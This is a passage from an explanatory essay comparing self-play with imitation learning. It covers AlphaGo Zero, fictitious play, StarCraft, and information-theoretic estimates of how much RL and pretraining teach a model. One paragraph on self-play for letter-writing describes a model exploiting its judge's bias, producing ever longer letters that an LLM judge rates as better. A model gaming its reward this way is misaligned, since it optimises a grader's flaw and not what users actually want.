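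The averaging proof for imitation still applies within each round, since a network that predicted the search perfectly would play only as well as the search. Anthony and colleagues similarly say that the gap between the network and the search limits how much one round can gain. But the limit on playing strength in each round is set by the current network combined with search, so it rises when the network improves, whereas human records do not improve as a model learns from them.

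The rules of the game decide who won, so the result doesn't depend on human judgement either. The program can also find good moves to which its own network gives almost no probability. At the root of each search, it replaces a quarter of the network's probability with random noise, which falls mostly on a few moves in any one position. Searching those moves usually confirms that they are bad, but occasionally one turns out to be good and becomes part of the network's training target. Lowering the temperature of a model trained on human games cannot make it find a good move that nobody played in those games.

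In theory, self-play is not limited by the record of human play, but that does not guarantee that a program will reach human level, let alone pass it. NeuroGo and RLGO, two earlier programs that learned Go from self-play, reached only a weak amateur standard.

### An opponent of equal strength

A program that trained against a fixed opponent would learn little while the opponent was far stronger, because it would lose every game whatever it tried. It would also learn little once it was far better than the opponent, because it would win even when it played badly.

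*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this using the Elo model, in which the probability of winning, P, is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. Learning depends on the slope of this curve, which is how much a slightly better policy raises P. The slope is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a player who wins 99% of the time. A small improvement therefore changes P about 25 times as much in the even match as in the lopsided one.

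In self-play, the two sides are evenly matched because the same program plays both. When it learns a new attack, it also has to face that attack, so the next games reward finding a defence. Nobody has to choose suitable opponents or decide when the program is ready for harder ones.

### What does limit it

Perfect play is the final limit on improvement through self-play. A game with finitely many positions and no hidden information has a best possible result from every position. A network that always chose a move leading to that result could not improve, because the search would have nothing to correct. Silver, Hubert and colleagues write that experts believe chess ends in a draw when both sides play optimally. If so, two perfect players would draw every game. The Elo scale has no maximum, but even a perfect player's rating would be only a finite distance above that of a strong opponent who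 often drew against it.

Long before that, available computing power sets a practical limit. Each training target takes up to 1,600 evaluations by the network, and AlphaGo Zero's first three-day run used 4.9 million games. Using fewer simulations can make the policy worse. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing moves with these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most probable moves plays one of them and scores 0. Training on its choice would lower the probability the network gives to the only good move.

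Danihelka and colleagues' remedy randomly draws the moves to examine according to the network's probabilities. It guarantees that the policy does not get worse on average if the search evaluates the moves correctly. The guarantee matters most when there are many more legal moves than simulations. With plenty of simulations, they write, the original method works well.

The size of the network matters too. A search finds a better move for one position at a time, and the network has to compress millions of these corrections into a fixed number of parameters. If it cannot represent a pattern, the search will have to correct the same mistake every time. Even after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search than with it. Limited capacity is not the only reason for that gap, because looking ahead almost always helps an imperfect network.

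The last limit is that the program learns only from positions that come up in its own games. If both copies avoid a type of position, neither gets any training in it. The noise at the root helps with single moves, but a good plan may need many unusual moves in a row, with no benefit until the end. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives an example from a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft useful.

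They therefore first trained their program, AlphaStar, to imitate human games, and then kept rewarding it for following human strategies. In a simplified test, the full system reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Without human data it reached 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Here human data supplied strategies that self-play alone had failed to find, which is almost the reverse of their role in the argument about a ceiling. An opponent can also exploit a program by steering it into positions it did not visit in training, even if the program is stronger everywhere else.

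### What the method needs

AlphaGo Zero's search needs a simulator, software that gives the exact position after any move. In Go, the rules are enough to write one. The simulator must be fast and use little computation, since the program examines far more positions in its searches than it ever plays. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, relaxes this condition by learning its own model of a game from interactions and searching in that model, as Danihelka and colleagues describe. It still needs to act in a real environment and see the results millions of times.

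The method also needs an outcome that a machine can decide. Even in Go, the score isn't well defined under the usual human rules if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, and a beginner program stops at odd moments. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives a score for any final board, and capped games at 722 moves.

The third condition, a two-player zero-sum game, is preferable but not strictly required. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the strongest reply to a move is also the best test of it. Search can therefore assume that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the player. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges in such games to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone,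 if there is also no hidden information. The proof covers idealised learning, not a neural network of limited size, but it explains why Go and chess suit self-play so well. With hidden information, or with interests that are not strictly opposed, self-play can cycle through strategies without converging.

### Rock-paper-scissors

A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the latest one can end up repeating old strategies. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the StarCraft program, uses this example and describes the agent as "chasing its tail".

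Suppose self-play produces a cycle in which every version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth version is identical to the first. Each version would pass AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test by 400 to 0, and a rating based only on matches between neighbouring versions would rise forever. Silver and colleagues met a milder form of this problem, which they call self-play bias. To keep AlphaGo's ratings realistic, they included results against human players.

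Self-play relies on transitivity, meaning that if player C beats B and B beats A, then C should also beat A. This fails in rock-paper-scissors because the best move depends on what the opponent plays. In Go, both players see the whole board, so every position has a move that guarantees the best achievable result however the opponent replies. A player that learns this move can keep using it against any later opponent.

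The usual fix is fictitious play, in which each new version trains against a mixture of all past versions. Suppose the first version plays rock and every later one plays whatever does best against the whole history. The second version plays paper, which beats rock. The third also plays paper, which beats the rock in the history and ties with the paper. After one rock and three papers, scissors does best, with three wins and one loss, and takes over. The runs keep getting longer: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, and so on.

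*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives exact counts for this sequence. The last column of the table, calculated from those counts, shows how much an opponent who knew the mixture could gain per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 0.22 |
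| 900 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.6% | 0.0022 |

The mixture approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors, which is the Nash equilibrium because no opponent can expect to gain against it. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) attributes the general proof of this convergence for two-player zero-sum games to Robinson in 1951. Only the mixture converges, however. The latest version keeps cycling from rock to paper to scissors forever, as *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows, so a developer has to deploy the mixture.

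Progress is also slow. In this game, cutting the opponent's gain to a tenth takes a hundred times as many versions, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that in other games the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The repair also depends on the game being zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts.

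The perfect strategy in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. Self-play can therefore converge exactly as expected in theory without producing superhuman play, if the game has no room for greater skill.

Most games lie somewhere between Go and rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, in which a single rating decides the result, and a cyclic part, in which every player's wins and losses cancel out. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that games such as Go and StarCraft II are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents the number of cycles among players of similar strength. Self-play makes progress as long as it gains general strength faster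 than it cycles among strategies of similar strength.

Vinyals and colleagues measured both effects in StarCraft. Naive self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, compared with 1,143 for training against an even mixture of past versions. But it forgot more. Its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. They did best on both measures by playing half the games against the current version and half against past versions, with more games against those that were hardest to beat. This gave a rating of 1,540 and a lowest win rate of 71%. For the full system they also trained "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

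### Why open-ended language is harder

Suppose a developer wants to use self-play to train a language model to write letters, such as one asking a landlord to repair the heating. The developer has no simulator of the landlord, but could have a second copy of the model play that part. The copy would respond as its training text suggests landlords respond, so the letters would improve only at persuading the copy. Sending millions of real letters and waiting for the repairs would show which letters work, but very slowly.

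The outcome is also hard to define. A letter might get the heating fixed but damage the tenant's relationship with the landlord, and there is no rule for deciding whether that counts as a win. The exchange isn't zero-sum either, since a clear and polite letter may leave both people better off. The writer has no opponent who benefits from exposing every weakness in the letter.

Search also loses much of its power. In Go, a program can compare at most 362 moves at each turn and compute the exact position after each one. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a half-written letter has no clear value. The program could still generate many letters and pick the best, but it would need a way to judge them.

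If the judge is another language model, training can reward the judge's mistakes. A judge that slightly favours long letters will get longer ones in each round, and both copies can rate the letters as improving. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model helps to produce its own supervision, the quality of the data still depends on the model's current errors. The paper's method avoids this by having a separate program play board games against itself and training the language model on written records of that program's searches, which software can check against the rules. Using human judges brings back the limit that Silver and Sutton described, because people can reward only what they recognise as good.

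Some language tasks meet more of the conditions. A proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, and tests can check whether a program gives the right outputs for the cases they cover. But these tasks have no opponent, so someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty. The model learns as little from a problem it always or never solves as it does from an opponent it always beats or always loses to.

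## Calculation: how much each method learns per unit of compute

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Counting bits gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from a token of text or from a reward, and dividing by the compute used gives a rate of learning. By this measure, next-token prediction is thousands to millions of times as efficient as RL on long tasks. But AlphaGo Zero's rate was about as low as that of a language model trained with RL, if we count only the results of its games.

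### Bits from a label and bits from a verdict

If a model gives a probability of p to the token that actually comes next, then seeing that token provides

−log₂ p

bits of information. This is the cross-entropy loss with a base-2 logarithm. A token that the model considered unlikely carries many bits, and one it was certain of carries none.

In RL, the model has to guess first, and the reward depends only on whether the guess was right. If a guess is right with probability p, the verdict "right" carries −log₂ p bits and the verdict "wrong" carries −log₂(1 − p). The average is:

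H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a right-or-wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row describes an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Seeing the right token narrows 100,000 possibilities to one, while a wrong guess rules out only one. The model would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of guessing the right token at least once.

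At a pass rate of 1%, more than four fifths of the information comes from the few attempts that succeed. A batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no successes, and the model learns almost nothing from such a batch. RL on hard tasks is therefore erratic as well as slow. A verdict carries the most information when the pass rate is 50%, and self-play between equal opponents keeps it there.

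### Can a verdict carry more than a label?

If the label is the correct answer, the verdict on a guess adds nothing to it, because anyone who sees the correct answer can work out whether the guess was right. RL therefore can't be ahead above p = 0.5, although it seems to be on a chart, where the two curves cross at that point, and in the last row of the table.

The middle column covers only the case in which the answer with probability p turns out to be correct, while the last column averages over both outcomes. Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Seeing the label gives 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits the rest of the time, which averages 0.47 bits. The verdict gives the same average, because learning that one of two answers is wrong reveals the other.

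With more options, the label pulls ahead. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the label carries 1.49 bits on average. A model that guesses according to these probabilities gets 0.91 bits from the verdict. For any given guess:

H(label) = H(verdict) + H(label | verdict)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the verdict, which is never negative. So on average, RL never provides more information per answer than training on the correct answer, whatever the pass rate.

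The argument depends on the label being correct, but labels from human text may not be. In the Go position where experts always play A but B wins more often, the expert's move shows only what experts play. A game in which someone tries B gives at most one bit of information, but that bit is evidence about whether B wins, which more copies of the expert's move would not provide.

It is harder to say how much of training takes place at pass rates where verdicts are informative. On a logarithmic scale, pass rates from 0.00001 to 1 cover five factors of ten, and RL does well only in the last, from 0.1 to 1. These factors of ten are equal shares of training only if each takes the same amount of compute. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and data, don't establish this because they describe loss rather than pass rates, and going from 90% to 99% reliability can take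 as much compute as reaching 90%. It is safer to conclude that difficult tasks start with low pass rates, so RL starts slowly on them.

### The gap in numbers

Toby Ord quantified the gap in his 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from a token at the start of pretraining. Once the model knows how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, because the context makes the next token fairly predictable.

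For RL, he assumed that each attempt yields at most one bit and divided that by the attempt's length in tokens. DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 tokens on a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. That is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that an attempt takes a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million. Pretraining's 3 bits per token is 30,000 times the first figure and 3 million times the second. The gap should widen as developers train on longer tasks, unless they find ways to give more feedback during an attempt.

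RL also uses slightly more compute per token. By the usual approximation, training on a token takes 6 operations per parameter, and generating it takes another 2. Generation is also slower on the same hardware because the model must produce tokens one at a time. These differences are small compared with the gap in bits.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit for pretraining does not prove that a model learns more from it. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He adds that bits differ in value, since success at a task nearly always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely matters.

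We can estimate how much the last caveat matters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a published scaling law in which about 2.4 bits of loss per token remain however large the model and dataset become. This part reflects things no model could predict, such as which colour a stranger will name as their favourite. The same formula gives a total loss of about 2.8 bits per token for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so nearly nine tenths of that model's loss is noise.

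To estimate how much a model has learned, Finzi and colleagues add up how far the loss on each token was above its final level. With their constants, this comes to about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens, or 0.09 bits per token. They warn that the method is a heuristic and that a more rigorous one usually gives a figure several times lower. Using the 0.09-bit estimate, pretraining's advantage over RL falls from 30,000 times to about 900 times for the shorter attempts, and from 3 million times to about 90,000 times for the longer ones. The RL figures are still only upper limits.

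### A fixed handicap does not flatten the curve

A method that learns 10,000 times less per unit of computing may sound as if it will soon stop improving, but that does not follow. Suppose that performance grows with the logarithm of computing C:

performance = a + b · log C

If RL gets only a ten-thousandth as much out of the same computing, the formula becomes:

performance = a + b · log(C / 10,000) = (a − b · log 10,000) + b · log C

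The handicap lowers the whole curve by a fixed amount but leaves the slope, b, unchanged, so every tenfold increase in compute brings as much improvement as before.

The curve flattens only if the handicap grows during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. When DeepSeek trained R1, the average response grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the attempts. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of attempts, this halves the curve's slope. A high pass rate also reduces the information per attempt, unless the developer supplies harder problems.

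The curve would still rise at half the slope. Limiting the length of attempts would recover some of the lost slope, but some problems need long attempts.

### Why so few bits can have a large effect

RL often takes a language model from barely managing a task to doing it reliably within hundreds or thousands of training steps, and sometimes produces a clear gain in ten. Pretraining produces no comparable gain in ten steps, so RL's speed needs an explanation if RL provides so little information.

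A plausible explanation is that the few bits RL provides all concern the goal. Most of the bits in a human solution concern its wording, layout and choice of examples, and next-token prediction penalises errors in all of these equally. The reward in RL depends only on success. A few bits can be enough if the model already has the right behaviour and only needs to select it. In the bit-counting experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues, the base model used the correct method in a quarter of its responses. Picking one option out of four takes two bits, far fewer than describing the method would take.

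*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains how training separates the useful bits from the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and half of them succeed. Each success raises the probability of everything in that attempt by half a unit, and each failure lowers it by the same amount. An opening phrase that has no effect on success appears in about 25 successes and 25 failures, so the changes cancel. A checking step that helps might appear in 30 successes and 20 failures, for a net increase of 5 units.

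The irrelevant phrase also gets a net push by chance, typically about 2.5. With 10,000 attempts, the push for the checking step grows to 500, while the chance push grows only to about 25. Imitation has no verdicts to compare, so it raises the probability of both the phrase and the checking step if both are in the record.

Morris and colleagues tested this by limiting how much a model could change. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only 13 extra numbers (26 bytes, or 208 bits) that adjust all its layers together. Training these numbers with RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Next-token training on written solutions raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and next-token training 84%. To match RL, next-token training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large.

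The RL run produced about 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes). At up to one bit per verdict, it could have received up to 90,000 bits, but the trained parameters could store only 208, so most of the gain on this test evidently required very little new information.

Much of the improvement on GSM8K may depend on how the test is run, because another table in the same paper lists the same model at 88.2% before any training, according to another team's evaluation. The gain was larger on harder problems, where the average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL could change only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it could change every parameter. The comparison with imitation is also imperfect, because the imitation runs used solutions that the model had not written. Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.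 They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining, and that Llama models needed larger updates.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* supports the basic result with experiments that compare full training with training a small add-on to a frozen model. In supervised training on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learning slowed. In RL on mathematics, even the smallest add-on did as well as full training. One of these RL runs had about 320,000 attempts, so its rewards provided at most about 320,000 bits of information, while the smallest add-on had 3 million parameters.

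The same arithmetic shows why RL on language needs a strong base model. Thinking Machines, an AI company, counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL. At one bit per attempt, that is less than a megabyte. If pretraining on a trillion tokens teaches a model 90 billion bits, learning that much from verdicts alone would take at least 17,000 times as many attempts. In practice it would take far more, because an untrained model almost never succeeds, so most verdicts would give it almost no information.

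### Giving a signal at every step

A developer can also increase the number of bits per attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that answers an arithmetic problem with "21". From the reward, the model learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or added incorrectly. If a teacher model grades every token, the amount of feedback grows with the length of the attempt instead of staying fixed.

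The teacher can be the same model as the student, given added reflections, as in *SRPO* (2026). According to the paper, methods that use a teacher's token-by-token grades match RL with sparse rewards in a tenth to a hundredth as many training steps. But this comparison leaves out the compute used to run the teacher, and many of the extra bits may concern wording, as they do in imitation. AlphaGo Zero's search also gives a signal at every move and, unlike a fixed teacher, improves along with the network.

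### Counting AlphaGo Zero's bits

Silver and colleagues do not report how much information AlphaGo Zero received, but their published settings allow a rough estimate. The three-day run used 4.9 million games. Each game has one winner, so the results supplied at most 4.9 million bits, slightly less than the 5.3 million that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, however, while DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a large part of the internet.

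The layer sizes that Silver and colleagues list add up to about 23 million parameters, so the game results provided only about a fifth of a bit per parameter. Training also used the search's move probabilities for every position, which are much more detailed. Naming one of the 362 possible moves takes up to 8.5 bits. Assuming a game lasts about 200 moves, that makes up to 1,700 bits per game. Each position requires up to 1,600 evaluations by the network.

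| Signal | Bits per game, at most | Network evaluations per bit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| The winner | 1 | 320,000 |
| The search's preferred move at each position | 1,700 | 190 |

Over the whole run, the search's preferred moves contain at most 8.3 billion bits. The true amount is smaller because the network usually predicts much of what the search will choose. In the earlier worked example, where the search reversed the network's preference between two moves, the correction was worth 1.9 bits. Even if the average correction was a tenth of a bit, the search would have supplied about 20 times as much information as the game results.

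Imitation takes far less compute per training target. A recorded human move can also carry up to 8.5 bits, and it already exists, whereas AlphaGo Zero has to run up to 1,600 evaluations to produce its own target.

Game results are the only part of the training signal that does not depend on the network's own predictions, and they provided one bit per 320,000 network evaluations. One evaluation takes about 16 billion operations, roughly what a language model with 8 billion parameters needs to generate a token. AlphaGo Zero's rate therefore falls between Ord's figures for RL on language models, one bit per 10,000 tokens and one per million. AlphaGo Zero still exceeded human level, so a rate this low does not by itself imply a ceiling there.

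### Where the network's knowledge came from

Software computed the search's bits from the rules and the network itself, so they brought in no outside information about Go. Silver and colleagues report supplying the rules, the scoring method, an input format that matches the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board leaves a position equivalent. It is puzzling that all this fits into a short program, yet the trained network has 23 million parameters and, combined with the search, plays better than any human.

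The standard theories of information imply that the network contains almost nothing new. In Claude Shannon's theory, a calculation with no random element cannot add information to its input. Andrey Kolmogorov's theory measures the information in an object x by K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a calculation f can add no more than its own length:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

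A short program containing the rules, the training method and a starting value for the random numbers could reproduce the whole network. In this sense, the network contains no more information than that program. Another short program could play perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end and choosing the best, but nobody could ever finish running it on a full-sized board.

A Sudoku puzzle has the same property. The clues determine the solution, so the solution adds no information in Shannon's sense. But a solved puzzle is still more useful than an unsolved one to someone with limited time. Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard theories fail here because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

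They propose a measure for observers with limits. Take some data X and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. Choose the one with the smallest total of

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

The second part is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call this the time-bounded entropy, and it measures what still looks random to the observer. They call the length of the chosen program "epiplexity", which measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can extract. A random string has almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than treating every string as equally likely. A string that just repeats 01 also has very little, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

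Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can increase epiplexity. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so each takes eight bits to write down. The researchers ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first.

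With rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly, and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the output was effectively random to them. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the networks learned more structure. The three programs were equally short and did the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 produced much that a network could learn. Computing therefore produces knowledge only if it creates patterns that a limited learner can find.

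In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others could write out intermediate rows first. With little compute, direct prediction worked better, and the networks appeared to learn how recurring patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, working step by step suddenly became better, probably because those networks had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply, since an observer with enough compute to apply the rule doesn't need the large stock of patterns that one with less compute does.

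Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. A player with unlimited time needs only the rules of chess, which fit in a few hundred bytes. A player with limited time needs to recognise good positions without calculating everything, and a network needs millions of parameters to store that knowledge. Self-play produces it through computation, one search at a time. Their argument here is by analogy, since they measured epiplexity for cellular automata and several kinds of data but not for self-play games. It fits the way AlphaGo Zero's network learns from the results of its searches.

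### Imitation can also create structure

The same theory weakens the case for a ceiling on imitation. Finzi and colleagues give two kinds of counterexample to the common view that next-token prediction only matches the process that produced the data. That view makes it reasonable to think that a model trained on human data cannot surpass human intelligence. The first kind is a pattern that is nowhere in the rule that produced the data, like those the networks learned from rule 54. The second is data that is easier to produce than to predict, as in Yudkowsky's list of primes and their products.

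They tested the second kind with sequences of eight symbols. A table gives the probability of each symbol following each other symbol, and a simple program uses the table to write a sequence. The network receives the table with some entries missing, followed by the sequence. To predict well, it has to use the given entries and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The networks learned to do both, and their loss fell to the theoretical minimum. The program never estimated anything, so the networks had learned a skill that the source of their data did not use.

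In a version with rule 30, where the missing information was hard to recover, the compute needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This fits the reply to Yudkowsky that a task can be arbitrarily hard without a real network ever mastering it.

The loss in bits is also a poor guide to what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format is harder to predict, and its loss stayed higher, but its epiplexity was also higher. After further training on two new tasks, the networks trained on the second format were clearly better than the others at judging who was ahead and about as good at solving puzzles. Higher epiplexity does not always help, since the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to the next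 task.

### Speed, breadth and ceilings

The number of bits per unit of computing affects how many subjects a model can learn. If a narrow skill takes about as many attempts as Thinking Machines' mathematics run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would cover about 17 such skills. This estimate is rough, because skills can overlap and practice at one may help with another. A verdict on a mathematics problem or the result of a game of Go contains information only about that subject, while a trillion tokens of text cover mathematics, Go, contract law and chess together. This supports Ord's view that RL trades breadth for depth.

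The highest level a method can reach depends on what its training information describes. Under the assumptions of the averaging proof, a network trained on even an unlimited number of games by the same players would only reach their average level. AlphaGo Zero got at most one bit from outside its own calculations for every 320,000 evaluations, but those bits recorded who won.

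## Experiments in Go: the same network trained on human games and on self-play

Silver and colleagues compared imitation and self-play directly. Besides AlphaGo Zero, they trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But when each network guided a search, AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting from random moves.

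### One architecture, two kinds of training

The human games came from KGS, an online Go server. Both networks had the same 20 blocks of layers and trained for three days. The human-trained network learned to predict the moves and winners of those games, while AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the results of its own searches and self-play games. Silver and colleagues then tested both networks' predictions on a separate collection of professional games. The table also includes a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

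| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The smaller self-play network was trained without human games, yet its top-ranked move matched the professional's move almost half the time. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since many Go positions have only one sensible move.

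The last column gives the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, scaled so that calling every game even would score 0.25. The human-trained network's error was about 17% lower than that, and the small self-play network's was about 29% lower. In the main text of the preprint, Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network "was better at predicting the outcome" of professional games. Their table shows the opposite, so the sentence is probably a slip.

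The comparison of errors is not quite fair, because networks that learn from human results tend to memorise them. Each game has many positions but only one result. An earlier human-trained network had an error of 0.19 on the games it trained on but 0.37 on new ones, which is worse than giving both players an even chance in every game. To limit memorisation, Silver and colleagues gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight when they trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero didn't need this precaution because it kept generating new games. Some of its advantage in judging positions may therefore come from having more results to learn from rather than from better play.

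The programs had 0.4 seconds per move in the test of playing strength. The human-trained program was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it and went on to lead by a large margin. The self-play network had become better at winning even though it predicted expert moves less accurately, which the theory allows when experts make mistakes.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. After three hours it chased captures greedily, much like a beginner. It then discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn.

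### What the comparison can show

The KGS games came from amateurs, so the human-trained network's loss to AlphaGo Zero doesn't show that a network trained on the best professional games would also lose, although the size of the gap makes that likely. The human-trained network predicted 62.0% of the moves in its training games and 60.4% in new KGS games. It had therefore not simply memorised its data, and more games of the same kind would probably not have improved its predictions much.

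Both players also used search, so the human-trained player was not a pure imitator. It could reject a move that amateurs like if the search found a refutation. The experiment compares how well the two networks guide a search, and does not measure whether the human-trained network alone played better than the people it learned from. Researchers have tested that separately with chess models trained only by imitation.

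Self-play also used more computing than training on human games, because AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own games. At 200 moves per game, this took up to 1.6 trillion network evaluations. AlphaGo Zero then trained on about 1.4 billion positions from those games. If training on one position takes as much computing as three evaluations, generating the games took about 360 times as much computing as learning from them. Silver and colleagues write that self-play needs "just a few more hours", which is true of elapsed time but leaves out the extra computing. Their experiment is good evidence that self-play reached a higher level, but it provides no evidence that self-play learned more per unit of computing.

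### AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and a human start

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. This is the best-known result, but it isolates the effect of human data less well than the comparison above because the two programs had different networks.

Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same self-play games. AlphaGo Zero's newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and predicting moves and winners with one network instead of two added about 600 more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the three-day AlphaGo Zero at about 4,500, roughly 760 points above AlphaGo Lee. The better network design might therefore account for much of AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee, though gains measured in one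 setting do not simply add up in another.

The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero then entered a tournament with the earlier programs, at five seconds per move.

| Program | Began with human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

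The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) gave the best human player, Ke Jie, a rating of about 3,700. If that rating scale matches the one used for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo Zero's network without search would win only about one game in forty against him. The scales are only roughly comparable, but it is fairly clear that AlphaGo Zero needed search to exceed human level, since its network alone played at about the level of a professional.

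AlphaGo Master shows that starting from human play does not hold a program to human level if self-play follows. It had the same network architecture, self-play method and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started by imitating human games and used hand-designed descriptions of the board. In January 2017 it won 60 online games out of 60 against the strongest professionals. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all 60 less than one time in twenty. According to Silver and Hassabis, it also beat Ke Jie.

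AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a match with two hours per player, close to the 87% win rate expected from their ratings. Starting from human games may have left AlphaGo Master at a lasting disadvantage, but its hand-designed inputs and the fast simulated games it used to help evaluate positions might also have held it back. The match result is not enough to separate these causes.

### Chess, shogi and a newer game

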